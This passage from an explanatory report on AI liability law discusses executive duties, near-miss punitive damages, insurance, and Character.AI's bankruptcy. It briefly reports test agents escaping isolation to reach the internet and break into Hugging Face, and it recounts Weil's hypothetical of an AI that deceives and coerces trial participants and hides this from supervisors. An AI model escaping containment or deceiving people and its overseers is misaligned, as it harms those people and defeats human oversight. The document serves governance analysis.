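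A recklessness standard could make individuals liable. A person is reckless if she knows about a serious risk and takes it without a good reason. Prosecutors would only have to show that an executive knew agents might break into something and let the test go ahead without proper isolation, not that she wanted a break-in. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wants developers to be liable for reckless design under the bill he is sponsoring with Chris Murphy, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

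But recklessness depends on what a particular person knew. One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't understand what that meant. If the people who knew weren't the ones who made the decision, perhaps nobody was reckless. An executive could even protect herself by making sure bad news didn't reach her.

A duty to supervise would remove that protection, because her liability would depend on whether she took reasonable steps to find out. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI when its Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations (Blumenthal, 2026). The answers might embarrass OpenAI's leaders under current law, but if those leaders had a duty like Abarca's, the answers could decide whether they paid a fine.

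This duty can also apply before anyone gets hurt, which allows much smaller penalties. To change the product manager's decision, a fine imposed only after an incident would have to exceed $7.6 million ($760,000 ÷ 0.10), and she probably couldn't pay it. If inspectors checked half of all launches and could fine her for skipping the isolation work, a fine of a little over $1.5 million would be enough ($760,000 ÷ 0.50).

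In Britain, a manager breaches this duty only if the company has broken a rule, so a similar duty for AI executives would require rules for their companies to follow. One such rule already exists in California, where SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks. A legislature could make a named executive responsible for ensuring that the company follows its framework. That would give developers even more reason to write undemanding frameworks, unless someone else set minimum requirements.

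### Blaming the wrong person

Personal liability often falls on people with little power. Wells Fargo, an American bank, fired about 5,300 employees over several years for opening accounts customers hadn't asked for. Many had done so to meet sales targets their superiors had set. At an AI developer, the easiest person to blame might be the engineer who set up the test, even if an executive had refused to give her another week to check it.

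Exempting junior staff altogether would go too far. Coffee thought most corporate crime happens at lower and middle levels, so an exemption would leave out many of the people who make the decisions. A better safeguard is to list senior managers' responsibilities in advance, as Britain does, so that they can't easily blame their subordinates. At Wells Fargo, regulators did eventually penalize the former chief executive, John Stumpf, who agreed in 2020 to pay $17.5 million and never work in banking again.

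Prosecutors may also need the company's help to find out who was responsible. Coffee (2022) argues that executives can be deterred but are hard to identify and prosecute, so the main use of corporate criminal liability is to make companies turn them in. Lund and Sarin doubt that companies will do this reliably, because the managers who would have to cooperate may want to protect their colleagues. A company might also offer prosecutors a junior employee instead. Leniency should therefore depend on evidence about who set the deadline and who could have moved it.

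### Too much caution

An executive who might lose her savings could become too careful. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if courts sometimes find careful employees negligent, employees will take excessive precautions or avoid useful work. A developer's head of research might cancel a test of a model's hacking abilities because a failure could end her career, and the company would then release the model without knowing what it could do.

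Clear rules make this less likely. If the law specifies the isolation and monitoring a test needs, an executive can run it and keep a record that she complied. Some extra caution is also good when the company would otherwise ignore harm to strangers. The argument for prison is weaker, because a mistaken sentence does much more damage than a mistaken fine, and judges and juries have little experience of what careful AI development looks like.

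The penalty should fall on the executive with the power to delay the release. If the law instead punished whoever had "safety" in their job title, sensible people would refuse the job unless they could stop a launch. The rule in Park's case similarly excuses officers who were powerless.

A company could undo the effect of personal liability by paying its executives' fines. The American rule on recovering pay forbids companies to reimburse executives for the pay they return, and Britain's financial regulator bans firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff. Polinsky and Shavell would allow reimbursement if the company and the employee together had to pay for all the harm, since the company would then bear the cost of any carelessness it encouraged. An AI developer that could cause more harm than it can pay for doesn't meet that condition, so a ban on reimbursement should cover its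 executives.

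## What if the harm is too large to pay for, or the courts are too slow?

Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion). But a court can take only what the developer has, so the developer expects to lose $10 million a year (0.001 × $10 billion). It would refuse to pay $20 million a year for a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent 50 times as much harm as it cost.

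The developer counts only 1% of the harm because its assets would cover only 1% of it. Higher damages wouldn't change this, and judges may keep damages down. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

A profitable company has more to lose than its assets, because bankruptcy would also end its future profits. The economist Randolph Beard noticed that a company that might go bankrupt has another reason to take care, because it pays for safety partly with its victims' money, since they can't collect what it has already spent. But if the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, this makes safety cheaper by only a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

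### Charging for near-misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused harm that its developer could afford to compensate, and the failure could easily have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. A jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion). Split among the 100 participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

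That award is large enough only if every such deployment leads to a near-miss. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion. The award against the developer with $10 billion needs a similar adjustment. That developer already expects to lose $10 million a year, which leaves $990 million of expected annual harm uncovered. If it has a near-miss once in ten years on average, punitive damages for each one have to be $9.9 billion ($990 million ÷ 0.10).

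An award of $9.9 billion would take almost everything the developer owns. If near-misses happened once in 20 years, the award would have to be $19.8 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Near-misses must be about 99 times as common as catastrophes for this developer to be able to pay the award. For a developer with $100 billion, nine times as common would be enough. The proposal therefore works best for rich developers, which need it least. It also works best the first time, because a developer that has paid $9.9 billion has little left to lose in the next disaster.

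Weil accepts that his proposal won't work if near-misses are unlikely, and that the cheapest ways to prevent near-misses might do less to prevent catastrophes, but he sees no strong reason to expect either problem. The second problem could be serious, because a developer that halved its near-misses would save $495 million a year (0.05 × $9.9 billion) even if a catastrophe remained just as likely. If it halved the chance of a catastrophe but had as many near-misses as before, it would save only $5 million a year unless juries noticed and reduced their awards. Such large awards would also give developers a much stronger reason to hide near-misses, which is the problem Ramakrishnan sees with liability in general.

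Juries would also have to estimate a risk that experts disagree about. If a jury thought the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in carried a one in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 million. At one in 1,000, it would be $1 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after a failure has revealed more about the model.

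A jury has more information than a regulator, although jurors who have just heard about a failure may exaggerate the danger. But a regulator can manage with a much rougher estimate of the risk. A $20 million precaution that would prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worth requiring if the chance of disaster is above one in 50,000. A regulator would therefore write the same rule whether it put the chance at one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, while a jury's award would be ten times larger at the higher estimate.

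American law is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil expects that victims could rarely prove either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near-miss did $10 million of harm, a punitive award of $9.9 billion would be 990 times the compensation.

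Weil notes that some precedents support punitive damages many times larger than the actual losses. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual losses, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Legislatures could remove the requirement of malice, as Weil suggests, but not this limit, because it comes from the Constitution.

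### When insurance makes a developer safer

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy its model only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. With insurance, the developer would start paying for the risk when it deployed the model, rather than after an accident.

But a company that expects its insurer to pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Whether insurance makes the company safer depends on how the insurer responds. Suppose a developer with $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. It could halve that chance by spending $8 million a year, which would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year. The table assumes the insurer charges what it expects to pay out.

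| Insurance | What the developer saves each year by taking the precaution | Does it spend $8 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | No |
| Full cover, cheaper for a developer that takes the precaution | $10 million | Yes |
| Full cover at the same price either way | Nothing | No |
| The same price either way, but the developer pays the first $5 billion | $2.5 million | No |

If the insurer can't tell which developers are careful, compulsory insurance ensures that victims are paid but gives developers less reason to be careful than they had without insurance.

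*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance could make AI developers safer, especially by preventing rare catastrophes that hurt strangers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research. In his view, insurers have the strongest reason to inspect their customers when a single accident could cost them billions, because they would lose too much by learning from accidents. They also take more care with a few large companies than with thousands of small ones.

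But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, and have helped customers hide information or meet safety requirements only on paper. Trout thinks clear, strict liability would make these tactics less useful, because a company could no longer avoid paying by appearing careful.

Trout recommends a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. This insurer could also pay for safety research, which a developer working alone may underinvest in because its competitors can copy the results. He would forbid a developer to rely on an insurer that it alone owns, because no outsider would then have money at risk or a reason to check the developer's work.

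Trout's main model is American nuclear power. The plants already had liability insurance when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The industry then set up its own safety institute and an insurer owned by the plants' operators. The institute inspects plants, and the insurer uses the findings to set premiums. Trout credits this system with making the plants much safer. But federal regulators could also close a plant, so the improvement doesn't show what insurance could do by itself.

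The evidence about small companies is better. The economist Judson Boomhower studied oil and gas producers in Texas after a new insurance requirement made it harder for them to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers did less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas, as we would expect if some of them had been profitable only because others paid for the damage.

Trout was surprised to find that being judgment-proof was not the main problem for the largest AI developers, at least for accidents costing up to $20 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion judgment might bankrupt Anthropic, but the company's revenue has since grown so much that it could probably survive one. He thinks competition and overconfidence distort the largest developers' decisions more than being judgment-proof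 does, and that an insurer that isn't competing with them could correct for both.

Trout chose $20 billion because he estimates that no company can buy more cover than that, but it would pay for only 2% of a $1 trillion disaster. The American property and casualty insurance industry has about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, so a law requiring each developer to insure against $1 trillion of harm would effectively ban the most dangerous models. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so developers there couldn't insure against Weil's awards for near-misses unless those states changed their rules.

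Congress dealt with uninsurable nuclear accidents by capping the industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Weil opposes a cap for AI because it would leave the public with the worst risks. Under a $20 billion cap, even a developer with unlimited money would expect to pay only $20 million a year for the one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

### Character.AI runs out of money

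A company can become unable to pay court judgments long before anyone suffers $20 billion of harm. Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In the first well-known lawsuit against it, Megan Garcia alleged in 2024 that the app was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company had settled her case and four others earlier in 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

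The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Character.AI still faced private lawsuits and investigations by American states and foreign regulators. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

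Character.AI partly blamed its bankruptcy on "potential litigation related liabilities", but its accounts suggest that it would have failed anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court statement. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, which losses of that size would use up within about a year.

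Character.AI's bankruptcy leaves little money for anyone who wins a case later. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. The winning bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, and Disney has offered another $20 million, mainly to license some of the technology. Together, these come to $44.7 million, which is less than the company owes even before any new judgment.

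The app will probably survive. Its buyer, Smirks and Pangs, agreed in November to buy it on the condition that the court free the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The court planned to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If the court accepts that condition, people the chatbots have already hurt can't sue the new owner, even though the same models will still be earning money. The buyer would be liable for new harm, so it has a reason to make the chatbots safer.

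The company's founders and investors had already been paid when Garcia sued. Two months earlier, in August 2024, Google had rehired the two founders and bought out investors in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The families also sued Google, which joined the settlements. Without a richer defendant, families who sue a failing start-up may recover very little.

Bankruptcy interferes less with orders to correct a product than with collecting damages. It pauses most private lawsuits against the company, but states can usually continue to enforce safety laws. They can get an order over a dangerous chatbot, but must wait with the other creditors to collect a penalty.

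### Years before a judgment

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that lawsuits often take several years and sometimes decades. Meta's penalty over Cambridge Analytica shows that even a rich company can put off paying for a long time. A start-up may no longer exist by the time a court rules against it.

Suppose a start-up has a 15% chance of going bankrupt each year and discounts future payments at 10% a year. If it owes $100 million in damages but won't have to pay for five years, its expected cost in today's money is only about $28 million ($100 million × 0.85⁵ ÷ 1.1⁵). Courts can add interest to make up for the delay, but victims can't collect interest from a company that has run out of money.

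Slow cases also leave other developers unsure what the law requires. Most strong claims settle, so judges rarely decide what counts as reasonable care. Garcia, for example, settled before a jury could decide whether the chatbot was defective.

A lawsuit can still change a company's behaviour before it ends, because the cost of defending a long case and the bad publicity can encourage the company to act. After families sued, Character.AI added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

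Weil replies that legislatures could settle the rules before anyone sues, and that developers respond to the liability they expect, not only to judgments. Legislation would make the law clearer, but it would not guarantee that a developer could still pay the damages when a victim won.

### Rules before anyone gets hurt

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that the choice between lawsuits and rules set in advance depends on four considerations.

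| Consideration | What it favours | How it applies to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the danger and how to prevent it | Liability, if companies know more than regulators | Developers usually know most about their own models |
| Whether companies can pay for the harm | Regulation, if the harm could exceed their assets | The largest could pay $20 billion, but probably not $1 trillion |
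| Whether companies might escape a lawsuit | Regulation, if harm is hard to trace, widely spread or slow to appear | Victims may not know which model harmed them |
| What the system costs to run | Usually liability, because courts act only after harm | Inspectors would have only a few large developers to visit |

The second and third considerations are strong arguments for regulating the most powerful models. Regulators can also enforce a rule with a penalty that developers can afford. The developer with $10 billion refuses the $20 million precaution because it would save the developer only $10 million a year. If inspectors had a 50% chance each year of catching the developer without the precaution, a fine above $20 million would change its mind (($20 million − $10 million) ÷ 0.50).

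The main argument for regulation over liability is that a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose better isolation of tests costs each developer $20 million and would prevent $40 million of harm at one but only $5 million at another. A regulator that can't tell them apart has to require it of both or neither. Requiring it of both would prevent $45 million of harm at a cost of $40 million, for a net benefit of $5 million. Full liability would do better, because only the first developer would pay for isolation, for a net benefit of $20 million. But if the first developer could pay only a quarter of the damages, isolating its tests would save it just $10 million. Neither developer would then do it, and requiring it of both would be better than relying on liability.

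Shavell concluded that the law should often use both regulation and liability. Regulators can require the precautions they know are worthwhile, and liability can encourage companies to do more. This works only if following the rules doesn't automatically protect a company from lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues also want both, but would choose regulation if they had to choose one. They accept that regulators will probably know less than developers, may fall behind the technology, and may come under the influence of the companies they oversee.

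Weil would rely mainly on liability instead. He argues that agencies will make some rules too strict and others too lax, and that developers facing liability would probably adopt any precaution that was clearly worthwhile. But the developer with $10 billion would turn down a $20 million precaution that prevents $1 billion of harm. Weil intends punitive damages to solve this, so his argument depends on near-misses being common enough and juries estimating the risk well enough.

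Developers also don't always use what they know. OpenAI's leaders missed the warning signs that one of its teams had seen in late May. A rule requiring staff to monitor every test and report escapes might have helped, and a regulator could have written it without understanding how the models worked.

Weil's argument is stronger for precautions that nobody has invented yet. No one knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe, so he thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level of ability could guarantee safety. Regulators can require a known precaution, such as isolating tests, but not a technique that doesn't exist. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for one, provided it expects to be able to pay for the harm.
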